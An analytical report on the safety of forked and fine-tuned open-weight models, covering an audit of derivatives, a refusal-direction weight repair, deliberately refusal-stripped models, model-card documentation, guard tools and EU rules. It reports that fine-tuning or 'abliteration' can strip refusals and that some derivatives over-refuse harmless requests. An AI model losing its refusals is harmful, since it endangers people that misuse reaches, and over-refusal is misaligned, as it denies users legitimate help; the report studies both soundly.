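| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | −18.5 | −8.2 | 29.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
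| Mean | −0.7 | 2.3 | 20.1 | 9.2 | 7.7 |

### What the averages hide

The mean safety loss of 4.9 points in the Llama group depends heavily on two models. One is the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B, which predates Meta's safety training, so it isn't a derivative of the aligned model and had no such training to lose. Without it, the mean falls to 3.1 points. The median of all eight models is about 2.5 points.

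The other is Aegis-SFT-DPO, whose maker trained it partly on a safety dataset. It may not descend from the aligned model either. Han and Takahashi measured how far each model's weights were from the aligned model's in one layer. The pretrained model, Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct were each 18.3% away, and the others were at most 3.8% away. The makers of Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct most likely started from the pretrained model. If so, the two scored low on safety because they never had the aligned model's safety training. The five remaining derivatives lost only 0.9 points on average.

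The Qwen group's average safety score didn't fall, but it combines a 13.5-point loss with an 18.5-point gain. Sushi-Coder, a model trained for competitive programming, is probably the audit's clearest example of accidental loss. The gain came from Qwen3-1.7B-FC, a model for operating other software, which also refused far more harmless requests. When asked for the birthday of the cartoon character Pikachu, it replied that it couldn't provide that information. A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score, so a gain like this is hardly an improvement.

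All four Qwen derivatives refused more harmless requests than the original aligned model, averaging 74% compared with about 54%. These benchmarks contain many harmless prompts that look dangerous, so the models would refuse far less often in ordinary use. Judged by safety scores alone, fine-tuning would appear to have done the Qwen models no harm.

The larger models don't show a steady loss of safety either. The derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.4 points on average and those of Qwen3.5-27B lost 2.3. General ability is the only score that fell for all 20 models, though it isn't a very good measure for the small Llama group. The aligned Llama-3.2-1B scored 16.9 out of 100, less than the 25% that guessing would earn on MMLU's four-option questions.

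All these scores depend on majority votes by three language models acting as judges. All three agreed on only 22.4% of 275,966 answers checked from repaired models, less than the 25% expected if each had picked between two labels at random. A separate AI judge agreed with the majority on 95% of sampled MMLU answers and 79% of those from HarmBench, but only 53% of those from CySecBench.

Some of the judges' labels are wrong. When DynaGuard, a guard model rather than a chatbot, was given a request for messages encouraging teenagers to take drugs, it classified the request as a violation and answered "No", but the judges recorded a successful attack. They also recorded one when a damaged 27-billion-parameter coding model replied with a string of punctuation.

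Errors like these can make a model appear to have lost safety when it hasn't, but random errors also make good and bad models look more alike. The aligned Llama's safety score started at only 55.8, which left less room for a collapse like the one Guo and colleagues found. The researchers also instructed every model to refuse unsafe requests, and some of these derivatives might do worse without that instruction. The audit shows that public derivatives differ a great deal and that many keep most of their measured safety, but the small average losses don't contradict the laboratory results.

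### A repair from the aligned model

Han and Takahashi's repair is a small change to the weights that they calculate once and apply to every derivative in a family. They ran the aligned model on harmful and harmless prompts, recorded its internal state at the end of each prompt and averaged the states for each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the model's internal space associated with refusing. The repair strengthens each layer's output along that direction, by a fifth in the small models. For those models, the calculation takes a minute or two on one older data-centre chip. Users can add the resulting file to a derivative or remove it without training.

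This repair is about as close as open models come to a security patch that can be applied to every fork. The table shows how much the researchers' main version of it changed scores on average.

| Models | Safety | Cyber misuse | Harmless requests | General ability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in the Llama-3.2-1B group | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| 4 in the Qwen3-1.7B group | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
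| 4 in the Llama-3.1-8B group | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| 4 in the Qwen3.5-27B group | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

The repair more than reversed the small Llama models' average safety loss and recovered about 55% of their overall loss. But it also made every group of models refuse more harmless requests, which was already the main problem with the small Qwen models. An earlier way of calculating the direction raised those models' cyber score by 26.8 points but left them refusing about 95% of the harmless requests.

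After the repair, Aegis-SFT-DPO gained 6.5 points overall, while Vikhr-Instruct, CyberXP Agent and code-instruct each lost between 1 and 2. When the researchers recalculated the direction with ordinary Alpaca instructions as the harmless prompts, Vikhr-Instruct's loss of 1.8 points became a gain of 0.5. They tried this on only one other model, where it reduced the safety gain from 4.6 points to 1.6.

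Two rival methods had similar safety gains on the small Llama models. SafetyLock, which adjusts the model's internal state as it runs, raised the safety score by 5.8 points but lowered the score for harmless requests by 13.8. RESTA, which adds a larger set of weight changes, gained 5.9 points on safety and 1.6 on harmless requests, and matched Han and Takahashi's method overall. Adding a ready-made change to someone else's derivative can therefore work, but each model needs testing to confirm that it has.

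The choice of judge matters even more here. By majority vote, the small Llama models gain 8.5 points in safety. When the researchers scored the same answers with one judge at a time, leaving out two of the eight models, one judge gave a gain of 12.1 points and each of the others gave a loss of 0.1. For the small Qwen models, individual judges' results ranged from a gain of 2.0 points to a loss of 22.0. Han and Takahashi treat the sizes of the gains as approximate, but the judges disagree so much that even the direction of the change is uncertain.

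The researchers calculated the repair and scored it with separate prompts from the same benchmarks, so it may do less well on other kinds of request. They didn't test it against attackers who adapt their prompts to the repaired model. They plan to control the release of the repair files because people could misuse them.

After a closure, all of this depends on somebody still having the aligned model. The aligned weights for Llama and Qwen are easy to find because many computers have copies. If upstream had published only a pretrained model, there would be no refusals to take the direction from. A repair for one family is unlikely to help another, since the directions for Llama and Qwen were almost unrelated. Because the repair strengthens refusals that upstream had already taught, a fork's maintainers would still need new safety training for requests that upstream never considered.

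### When the change is deliberate

The makers of four models in the audit also tried to remove refusals on purpose, and the changes in those models' safety scores ranged from a gain of 3.8 points to a loss of 6.4. Sushi-Coder lost more than any of them. The small Llama derivative called Abliterated, a common name for models altered this way, still refused the request about teenagers and drugs. The changes may have been incomplete, the instruction to refuse unsafe requests may have offset them, or the judges may have missed the difference. Neither a model's label nor its safety score reliably shows what its maker intended.

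Whether developers meant to remove a model's refusals determines whether they will want a repair. A developer who finds that their coding model now helps with phishing will probably welcome a fix that takes two minutes to install, but someone who wanted the refusals gone won't install it.

Deliberate changes can also add refusals. In April 2025, Microsoft released its own version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters (*MAI-DS-R1 data summary card*). The original avoided some political subjects, including questions about Chinese government and history. Microsoft wanted its version to answer those questions and to refuse harmful requests more often. According to the model page, *MAI-DS-R1*, Microsoft trained it on 110,000 safety and refusal examples from Ai2's Tülu 3 and about 350,000 multilingual examples that Microsoft wrote on subjects where it considered the original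 biased.

Microsoft used one organisation's public safety data to retrain another's model, DeepSeek-R1. According to a second page, for Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* on the Azure cloud service, DeepSeek-R1 itself wrote the reasoning and answers for both sets of examples. This saves a great deal of work, but the new model's refusals may depend partly on how well DeepSeek-R1 already handled those requests.

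Microsoft tested MAI-DS-R1 on 3,300 prompts about previously blocked subjects, in 11 languages, and on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench. It reports that the model gave fewer harmful answers than either the original or R1-1776, a version by the AI search company Perplexity that also answers the blocked questions. The model page states that MAI-DS-R1 "blocked 99.3%" of the samples on previously blocked subjects, but "blocked" seems to be a slip for "answered", since the page presents the figure as a success. Reasoning ability stayed about the same. Microsoft published these comparisons itself. It warns that the model may still produce unsafe content and advises users to add their own filters and monitoring.

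MAI-DS-R1 shows that a company with enough computing power can change what a very large model refuses without ruining it. It also shows why a single safety score can mislead. Microsoft removed the DeepSeek refusals it regarded as censorship and strengthened those it regarded as protection, but another maintainer might classify them differently.

Microsoft's MAI DS R1 is less encouraging as an example of continued maintenance. DeepSeek hadn't closed its model line, so Microsoft wasn't taking over from anyone. The Azure page lists the model as version 1, and the Hugging Face page showed 284 downloads in a month and no company hosting it. OpenRouter connects users to hosted models, and its listing, *MAI DS R1*, shows that no provider there had served the model since 12 December 2025. Even if a retrained model is safer than the original, it protects very few people when few use it.

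### Starting again in image models

The makers of image tools faced something closer to a closure in 2024. In June, the companies Invoke, Comfy Org and Civitai (a site for sharing image models and derivatives) announced the Open Model Initiative, a project to build openly licensed models for images, video and audio. Civitai (2024) complained that recent models had come with restrictive, non-commercial licences and "compromised capabilities", but did not say whether safety filtering was part of the problem. SiliconANGLE's *Linux Foundation’s latest initiative aims to promote ‘irrevocable’ open-source AI models* (2024) links the project to Stability AI's licence change for Stable Diffusion 3, a well-known image model.

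Unlike OpenTofu's backers, the Initiative's founders planned to start from scratch, so they would have had to redo all the safety work but could also have made different choices. One of their criteria was that the model should be "ethical", by which they meant addressing well-founded complaints about the use of artists and other people without their consent, while still recognising fair use. The newsletter Diffusion Digest reported that some in the community were already worried about censorship. Unlike a company, which can simply decide, a community project has to settle such disagreements among its members.

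When the Open Model Initiative joined the Linux Foundation in August 2024, it planned to prepare a transparent dataset, complete a test model for red-teaming and release an early version by the end of the year (Linux Foundation, 2024). By June 2026 its Hugging Face page listed six datasets and one model, SVQVAE. Its name suggests a component that compresses images, not a complete image generator. LF AI & Data, the foundation's AI branch, describes a second phase devoted to shared training recipes, evaluation standards and quick training exercises.

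Those recipes and standards may prove useful to other developers. But people who wanted a maintained replacement for Stable Diffusion in 2024 didn't get one from the project on its original schedule, and there was no finished generator to red-team.

Some of the founders did safety work separately. *Safety By Design Three Month Progress Report 2*, from the child-protection non-profit Thorn, records that Civitai signed up to Thorn's commitments in April 2024 and Invoke in July. Both agreed to report on their progress every three months. The commitments do not bind people who run a downloaded image model at home.

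## Who tests, documents and answers for a forked model

Civitai and Invoke agreed to report on their safety work, but most people who publish a derivative have made no such promise, and the model card is usually the only account of what they did. In researchers' counts, the share of cards that cover safety ranges from about one in ten to three in four.

### Counting safety documentation

Han and Takahashi used a language model to read the cards of 1,298 derivatives, selected by keyword from 2,688. They found that 82% of the cards described the derivative's task and 28% named the training data, but only 147 (11%) documented any safety aim or measure. Cards without the keywords are unlikely to document safety work, so the share for all 2,688 derivatives is probably closer to 5%. Not all of the 147 are reassuring, since Abliterated has a "Yes" for its safety note in the researchers' list of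 audited models because its maker documented removing the refusals.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, out of 2.9 million on Hugging Face. It used a program that turns a model's page into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable record of what the model is and what went into it. The program found a safety-risk assessment for 9,555 models (9.8%). It probably missed some, because it found no statement of intended use for any model, although model cards often have a section headed "Intended Use", including those for Meta's Llama models.

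The two high figures come from smaller samples. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 cards and found some mention of safety evaluation in about 65%, much of it superficial. Chae and colleagues found safety-specific fields in 376 of the 500 most-downloaded models (75.2%).

| Study | Models | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Takahashi | 1,298 derivatives of four small models | A documented safety aim or measure | 11% |
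| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | A safety-risk assessment that a program could find | 10% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 models of many types | Any mention of safety evaluation | About 65% |
| Chae and colleagues | The 500 most-downloaded models | Safety-specific fields | 75% |

Much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for safety-related words, so their study can count a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" as safety information, though it is hardly a risk assessment. They complain that many cards give only this kind of warning, without describing a test or a failure.

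The samples also differ in who developed the models. Many of the 500 most-downloaded models come from large companies that employ people to write documentation. Popularity itself doesn't seem to explain the difference in documentation, because downloads within that sample had almost no relation to how much a card covered. The developer mattered much more. Meta and Google wrote a lot about safety, while Qwen wrote little.

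*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models and found that derivatives tend to have shorter cards than the original models, with more text from templates or automatic generators. A third of all the models had no card, and the median card was 238 words long. For an ordinary derivative, then, one in ten is a better guess than three in four, and may still be too high.

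### When the card describes another model

A long model card can mislead more than a short one if it was written for a different model. The Hugging Face page for arpecious's *Optime-30B* is headed "Muse Glimmer Model Card", names Meta's Superintelligence Lab as the author, and reproduces Meta's card for Glimmer, including Meta's test results. DeepInfra's *Muse-Glimmer-30B* (2026) has the same card, but DeepInfra is a hosting company that offers Glimmer under its real name.

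Optime's page describes no change to the weights and gives no reason for the new name, so Optime could be an exact copy of Glimmer or a version that arpecious fine-tuned. Meta's results apply to an exact copy but may not apply to a fine-tuned version. Users could compare the checksums (short codes that change if a file does) of Optime's files with those of Meta's. Matching checksums would show that Optime is an exact copy, but different ones wouldn't prove fine-tuning, because somebody might only have converted the files to another format.

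The copied results are limited evidence even about Glimmer. For common uses such as chatbots, Meta tested Glimmer with filters on its inputs and outputs, which someone who downloads the weights may not be running. Meta tested Glimmer's knowledge of biology and chemistry directly, but it inferred the ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control from Glimmer being generally weaker than Muse Spark 1.0. A reader who applies those ratings to Optime makes a second inference that nobody has justified.

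The card also lists Meta's Hugging Face page as the place to report bugs. A user who found a fault specific to Optime would therefore report it to a company that may not know the model exists.

Optime had only ten downloads in a month, so few people can have been misled. But copied documentation also affects the surveys. Erfan and colleagues scored every model's documentation for completeness, and 269 models tied for the highest score. Many of these were redistributed or compressed versions of well-known models such as Llama and Qwen. A compressed copy can therefore have documentation as complete as the original's even if no one has tested the compressed version.

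Other people who republished or modified Glimmer were clearer about what they had done. Featherless' *Muse-Glimmer-30B* (2026) describes a copy from the chip company Positron AI as unmodified, with weights byte-for-byte identical to Meta's, and refers readers to Meta's card for the evaluations. ConicCat's *Gleam-30B* is a version of Glimmer fine-tuned for fiction and role-play. Its card gives the method, the hardware and both datasets, including which models wrote the better and worse answers in one of them, but it has no safety results. A careful user will at least realise that Gleam needs testing, which they might not learn from Optime's page.

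Even an honest safety note on a derivative's model card is weak evidence of how the model behaves. In Han and Takahashi's audit, Aegis-SFT-DPO had such a note but did much worse on safety than Vikhr-Instruct, which had none.

### What a fork can test without upstream

A small team can do a good deal of testing without the upstream developer's help. All 15 benchmarks in Han and Takahashi's audit are public, and so are the weights of the three models they used as judges. The team can also run the last upstream version on the same prompts to see whether a weakness is new or inherited. Free test harnesses, which run prompts through a model and record the scores, are easy to find, and one of the best known is Inspect, from Britain's AI Security Institute.

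This testing is cheap. DeepInfra charges $0.30 per million input tokens for Glimmer and $1.20 per million output tokens. If the audit's 12,538 prompts average 200 tokens and the answers 500, the full set costs about $8. If the model reasons at length and writes 5,000 tokens per answer, it costs about $75. Three judge models at the same price would add roughly $10. Computing costs therefore don't explain why so few derivatives come with safety results. A hobbyist may not know how to run the tests, or may not think testing is their job.

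Han and Takahashi's judges often disagreed with one another, so somebody has to read a sample of the answers. Eight of the 15 benchmarks date from 2023 or earlier and none from 2026, so newer models may have seen the questions in training, and the questions can't include the latest jailbreaks. A fork's maintainers can use these benchmarks to check that old refusals still work, but they need new attacks to learn much about new weaknesses.

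Some tests are out of reach for most forks, as the rough judgements in this table show.

| What the maintainers want to know | What they need | Can a small team do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model refuse known harmful requests and answer harmless ones? | Public benchmarks and one or two chips | Yes |
| Has it become less safe than the upstream version? | The same, plus the upstream weights | Yes |
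| Does it resist new jailbreaks? | Skilled testers who keep returning to it | Partly |
| Can it attack computer systems by itself? | Isolated networks and security specialists | Rarely |
| Can it help someone make a biological weapon? | Biologists, restricted questions and secure handling | Hardly ever |
| Can it make sexual images of children? | Legal authority to test, in many countries | Hardly ever |

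A fork's maintainers can repeat only some of the biology tests Meta ran on Glimmer. Meta used question sets on laboratory work and dangerous knowledge, at least one of which, WMDP, is public. It also used its own suite, which covered the practical obstacles that would stop a real attacker, and the maintainers can't run that. They can use WMDP as a rough check for added dangerous knowledge. Glimmer scored 86.5% on the biology questions. If a derivative scores about the same, its maker probably hasn't added much dangerous knowledge. If it scores well above that, the maker should ask a specialist before publishing it. WMDP won't detect lost refusals, because it tests a model's knowledge and not whether it refuses harmful requests.

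### Who tests open weights now

Government institutes do some of the specialist work, mainly on original models from large developers. In September 2025, America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, published tests of three DeepSeek models. With a common jailbreak, the most secure one complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests many leading models before release, by agreement with their developers. Neither institute is known for regularly testing derivatives.

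It makes sense for governments to test original models first, because dangerous abilities usually come from the original training and a serious flaw in a base model may affect thousands of derivatives. But testing the original can't show whether someone accidentally removed a refusal in later training.

Han and Takahashi's audit may be the closest thing to government testing of derivatives, since both work at a Japanese national research institute. They found 6,173 derivatives across all the model sizes they studied and tested 19, or about 0.3%. The audit was a research project, and nobody has committed to repeating it when the next version of each model comes out.

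Testing the derivatives that people use might be affordable. When Erfan and colleagues collected their data, only about 3% of the models on Hugging Face had more than 100 downloads, and 82,591 of those were text-generation models. At Glimmer's prices, running all of these text-generation models through the 15 benchmarks would cost roughly $2 million to $7 million, including the judges. Most are probably smaller than Glimmer and cheaper to run, although loading so many different models would add to the cost. A public body could start by testing the thousand most popular derivatives for less than $100,000 in computing.

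Private testers could do this too, but they have less reason to. A company that ranks models attracts readers by testing the newest releases. A derivative's maker may welcome a free safety test, but is unlikely to pay for one whose results could put users off.

### LLM Guard and its fork

Forks also depend on other people to maintain their safety tools. LLM Guard was a popular free toolkit from the security company Protect AI. Its scanners check a model's inputs and outputs for things such as passwords, personal data and prompt injection (instructions hidden in the input to make a model disobey its operator). According to its repository page in 2024, its developers were "constantly improving and updating" it.

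The cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks later bought Protect AI. Cankurt's *LLM Guard* dates the toolkit's last release to May 2025. The software directory DEV.co's *llm-guard* gives 15 December 2025 as the repository's last update, with 37 issues open. According to Ben's *LLM Guard Is Archived*, the repository became read-only on 9 July 2026. Ben works for Grepture, which sells a competing product, so Ben's advice to switch is self-interested, but Cankurt also lists the toolkit as archived. Ben attributes the archiving to changed priorities after the acquisition, which fits the dates, though they don't prove it.

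The last release came 14 months before the archiving, so even users who had installed the latest version ran an ageing tool for more than a year before getting a clear sign that work had stopped.

LLM Guard is still under the permissive MIT licence, and people can still install the toolkit, but they no longer get fixes for security holes or scanners that recognise new kinds of password and access key. Cankurt adds that Protect AI's detection models on Hugging Face are also unmaintained. These are small models trained to recognise attacks, so they will gradually miss more as attackers change their methods.

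LLM Guard has at least one fork, which began before the toolkit was archived. PyPI's *LLM Guard Rails*, the fork's page on the main download site for Python software, lists fixes for two known vulnerabilities and several bugs, and a new scanner for threats to AI agents. It doesn't list any retraining of the inherited detection models. The toolkit's code was much easier to continue than its models, because the maintainers could fix a vulnerable library by requiring a newer version, but to improve a detector they would need examples of recent attacks and a way to test the result.

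The installation instructions on the fork's page give the command for "llm-guard", which is the original package. A user who copies the command may think they have moved to the maintained version when they have reinstalled the abandoned one.

Modified copies of Protect AI's prompt-injection detector are still appearing. HikmaAI's *INT8 ONNX export of protectai/deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* (2026) is a compressed version half the size of the original, and its page states that the model was not retrained. A hurried user could still see the new date and publisher and assume the detector is up to date.

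Ben advises against forking the toolkit without people to maintain it, because the fork would take extra work and be no better maintained than the archived repo. The same applies to a model fork that includes a guard model, since its maintainers have two models to look after.

### Purple Llama and ROOST

Meta's safety tools create a similar dependence. In December 2023, Meta launched Purple Llama, a collection of free tools for people who build on open models. It includes CyberSecEval, a set of security tests, and Llama Guard, a guard model. Five of the 15 benchmarks and about a quarter of the prompts in Han and Takahashi's audit come from CyberSecEval. Anyone who uses the audit's harness to check a Llama derivative therefore relies partly on tests that Llama's developer wrote.

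That reliance isn't a serious problem for the existing tests, since anyone can keep running a copy. Llama Guard is harder to keep up to date. Mozilla.ai's guide to *Llama Guard* describes software that sends a prompt or answer to the guard model, which labels it safe or unsafe and identifies any hazards from a list of 14. Mozilla.ai can maintain that software, but the labels come from Meta's weights.

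Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, is built from Llama 4, so it belongs to the model line that Meta has stopped developing. Meta still offers its protection tools to developers and could train a successor from Muse, but it isn't obliged to. A fork's maintainers should check when Meta last retrained the guard, because Meta could still list it on its site without working on it.

Robust Open Online Safety Tools, or ROOST, is a non-profit that aims to bring such tools together in one place. It started in February 2025 with more than $27 million from technology companies and foundations for its first four years. Its backers include OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox. Much of its work is on tools that help online platforms find and review harmful material. These tools are useful to a company that hosts a model, but they don't test the model itself.

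ROOST also worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight guard models that OpenAI published in October 2025. The models take a written policy along with each message and classify whether the message breaks it. To cover a new kind of abuse, a fork's maintainers can edit the policy and test the change without retraining the guard. That suits a small team, although a guard this large costs more to run than a small detector and can still misapply the policy.

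ROOST has several sponsors, so one acquisition is less likely to end its work than if a single company owned the repository, and maintainers of different forks can improve the same tools. But ROOST still depends on its sponsors. OpenAI trained the guard models, and if it lost interest, ROOST would need computing power, examples and specialists to replace them. As with the software forks that joined a foundation, shared governance protects a project better against a change of terms than against a lack of staff. LLM Guard's terms never changed, but it needed someone to pay its engineers.

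### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly whoever develops it and places it on the European market under their own name. Providers must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If a model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

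The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 say, as a rough guide, that someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. For an ordinary model, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, so someone who becomes a provider by modifying a Meta model would document their own training data but not Meta's.

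Few fine-tuning runs come near these figures. ConicCat trained Gleam for five hours on one H200 chip, which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the training used at most 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. The lowest of the guideline's figures, a third of 10²³, is nearly two thousand times higher. A much more ambitious team that repeated all of Ai2's later training of Olmo 3 would probably not become a provider either, because it would use only about a sixth of the chip-hours that Ai2 spent on the whole model.

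There is a good case for setting a high compute threshold before someone who modifies a model takes on the full set of duties. A volunteer who adapts a model to write better dialogue shouldn't need a lawyer, and people can estimate the compute they'll use before they start. Most of the ordinary duties concern training data, and a small modification adds little of it. If the full set applied to every derivative, people might stop publishing derivatives or stop documenting them.

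But the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its safety has changed. Guo and colleagues found that 100 harmless training examples can be enough to undo most of a model's refusals. Under the guideline, a change that uses so little computing has almost no legal significance. A rule based on measured behaviour would fit the risk better, but somebody would have to test each derivative to find out whether the rule applied. A compromise might be to require a short safety test only from people who offer a derivative commercially or whose derivative has many users.

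American law leaves a similar gap. Chae and colleagues point out that California's frontier AI law applies mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it too is aimed at the largest developers.

Someone below the threshold may still have duties for a product. A company that uses a derivative to screen job applicants can be the provider of a high-risk AI system under other parts of the Act, however little it changed the model. The EU's new product liability rules also cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026. They treat anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control as its manufacturer, however much computing the modification used. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. A hobbyist who shares a derivative on those terms is therefore much safer than a company that sells access to it.

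### Whether revenue-limited licences are open enough

The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from the two documentation duties, but not from the duties on copyright and training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute it, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use.

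Under the Commission's guidelines, a model doesn't qualify for the exemption if its licence forbids commercial use, restricts use above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. MiniMax M2.7 clearly doesn't qualify, because any commercial use needs permission. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Muse Spark Open very likely don't either, because large hosting companies need a separate agreement. The guidelines exclude user limits even though these affect only the largest companies, so a revenue limit probably isn't acceptable just because it affects few companies. Glimmer's Apache licence and DeepSeek V4-Pro's MIT licence have none of these restrictions, but a model with systemic risk loses the exemption whatever its licence.

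A derivative's licence label may be wrong. Laufer and colleagues found that labels tend to become more permissive from one generation to the next, for example changing from Llama's custom licence to Apache, and that these changes sometimes depart from the upstream terms. Putting an Apache label on a derivative of Kimi K3 doesn't remove Moonshot's conditions. A company that relied on the label could host the model without the contract it needs and wrongly assume that the model qualifies for the exemption.

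### How a fault would reach the users

Glimmer's card directs bug reports to its Hugging Face page, where discussions are normally public. A tester who found a phrase that bypasses Glimmer's safety training and followed the card literally would be publishing a working attack. Valkey, by contrast, has a private mailing list for reports.

Meta might then train and publish a corrected Glimmer. DeepInfra could test the new version and switch all its customers over at once. People who run Glimmer themselves would have to notice the release and download it. Positron AI's copy would presumably stay as it is, because it is meant to be a fixed version for building and testing software.

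Gleam's users would depend on ConicCat. ConicCat trained Gleam with LoRA, so it might be possible to add the same extra weights to the corrected Glimmer. Otherwise, ConicCat could repeat the five hours of training. Either way, somebody would have to test the result, and ConicCat has no obligation to do any of this. Optime's users might hear nothing, since anyone warning the makers of Glimmer derivatives would first have to realise that Optime was one.

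Uploaders can tag a derivative with the name of its parent, which makes some derivatives traceable. Laufer and colleagues used these tags to draw family trees. One version of IBM's Granite model had 146 descendants across several generations, but only 18 came directly from IBM's original. If IBM warned only the makers of those 18, the makers of the other 128 would get the warning only if someone passed it on. Tags can also be missing or wrong, and they don't cover models that companies modify and keep private.

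Security teams also need an identifier for the fault. LLM Guard Rails could list its repair of a vulnerability under CVE-2026-26007, which any scanner can search for. A jailbreak normally gets no such identifier, and there is no agreed way to record which derivatives it works on. A jailbreak may fail on one derivative and work better on another, so a list of a model's descendants shows only which models to test.

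Bills of materials might help. In the study by Erfan and colleagues, every record included the model's name and version, which is enough for a company to list the models it uses. The fields they counted did not include the parent model, which someone tracing an inherited fault needs most. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would list the models a derivative came from and the source of its safety behaviour. If that information were machine-readable, a company could search its own records for Glimmer and find Gleam.

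Hugging Face is probably best placed to send the warnings, since it holds the tags and can contact the uploaders. It could privately notify the uploader of every model descended from the faulty one, and later put a public warning on each model's page. But the notices wouldn't reach people who had already downloaded those models. Someone running an old copy of Gleam on a laptop would have to go back to its page to learn that anything was wrong.

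## How open-core strategies decide which safety features are released

People who continue a model start with the safeguards its developer published. A company with an open-core strategy has to decide which safeguards to give away. Elastic made some of Elasticsearch's paid security features free in 2019, two years before it relicensed the software, possibly because a competitor had started giving similar features away.

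### Elasticsearch's paid security

The free version of Elasticsearch used to have no login by default. The Hacker News (2019) reported that thousands of badly configured servers had exposed sensitive data about millions of people. Elastic sold the missing protections in its Gold subscription, which included encrypted connections, user accounts and role-based access control (limits on what each kind of user may see or change).

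Amazon released Open Distro for Elasticsearch, a free edition with its own security features, on 11 March 2019, according to Sematext's *Open Distro for Elasticsearch Review*. On 20 May, Elastic released two versions that added no new features but made some of its paid security features free. The table combines Elastic's announcement, Sematext's list and the Open Distro release notice.

| Security feature | Amazon's edition, March 2019 | Elastic's edition, from May 2019 |
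|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connections | Free | Free |
| User accounts | Free | Free |
| Role-based access control | Free | Free |
| Login through a company's staff directory | Free | Paid |
| Single sign-on | Free | Paid |
| Limits on which documents or fields a user can see | Free | Paid |

Elastic matched Amazon by giving away the protections that keep strangers out of a database, but it kept charging for those that large organisations need most. That makes commercial sense, because a bank will pay to connect a database to its staff directory, while a start-up that can't get encryption for free may use Amazon's version. Packt Hub (2019) quoted one user, Johannes Gilger, who wrote that day that he had been "so close to switching" to Open Distro and guessed that Amazon's pressure had worked. Gilger may well be right, though the bad publicity from the leaks also gave Elastic a reason to act.

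Free protection already existed, so Elastic's prices don't fully explain the leaks. Search Guard, a security add-on begun in 2013, always had a free edition with encryption, passwords and access control. Elastic released its own paid product two years later. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, says it built Open Distro's security with the company behind Search Guard. Elastic sued that company for copyright infringement, and AWS replied that its own checks had found no evidence for the accusation. The administrators of the exposed servers could have installed Search Guard, but they would have had to know they needed it and set it up themselves. Elastic's change in 2019 removed the cost, but administrators still had to turn security on until version 8 enabled it by default in 2022.

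Elastic also kept the newly free features under its own licence, outside the Apache-licensed code, so AWS still complained after the change that "open source Elasticsearch lacks even basic security features". When Amazon forked Elasticsearch in 2021, it could copy only the Apache-licensed code. OpenSearch took its security features from Open Distro, and would have started without a login if Amazon had not already built them there.

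### OpenTofu's state encryption

Terraform records everything it manages in a state file, which often contains passwords in plain text. HashiCorp's hosted service encrypts the state files it stores, and so do the large cloud storage services, but the free program wrote them unencrypted. Users had asked for built-in encryption for years. OpenTofu's developers added it in April 2024, about eight months after they forked Terraform. Their version encrypts the file on the user's machine before saving it, so someone who steals a copy from storage can't read it without the key.

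HashiCorp had a commercial reason not to add state-file encryption to free Terraform, since people who worried about their state files were more likely to pay for its service. It also had engineering reasons, because a user who loses the key loses the record of their infrastructure, and encryption breaks other tools that read the file. HashiCorp later gave free Terraform users a way to keep some secrets out of the file, so it does not seem to have been determined to reserve that protection for paying customers.

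Both cases suggest that a developer can't profit for long by withholding a safeguard that users want and outsiders can build. But a lot of AI safety work produces safeguards that users don't want. The owner of a database wants to keep strangers out of it, while a model's refusals mostly protect other people from the person using it. Someone planning a phishing campaign won't switch to a model that refuses more reliably, and ordinary users may leave it if it also refuses harmless questions. Competition could therefore lead developers to release better protection against prompt injection, which customers want, but not better refusals of requests about nerve agents.

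### Why developers release some safeguards and keep others

Refusals are the easiest safeguard to release because they are already in the weights. They also protect the developer's reputation. If Meta published a model that explained how to make a chemical weapon, most people would blame Meta even if someone else was running it.

Releasing a safeguard can also make it a standard. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) describes how the Llama models gave Meta influence over the industry, while rivals earned more by selling access to closed models. Free safety tools can bring similar influence. A company that adopts Meta's guard model also adopts Meta's list of hazards, at least at first, and other developers may then measure their models against the same list.

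Developers also have reasons to withhold safeguards. A hosted service that monitors for abuse and filters out bad answers is worth more to a cautious customer than the weights alone. Running the service also gives the developer data. On its developer site, Meta charges $4.25 per million output tokens for Muse Spark 1.3, but only $0.20 if the customer lets it use the traffic to improve its products. Meta evidently values that traffic highly, and some of it presumably shows how people get around the safeguards. A fork's maintainers would not have this kind of data unless they also ran a popular service.

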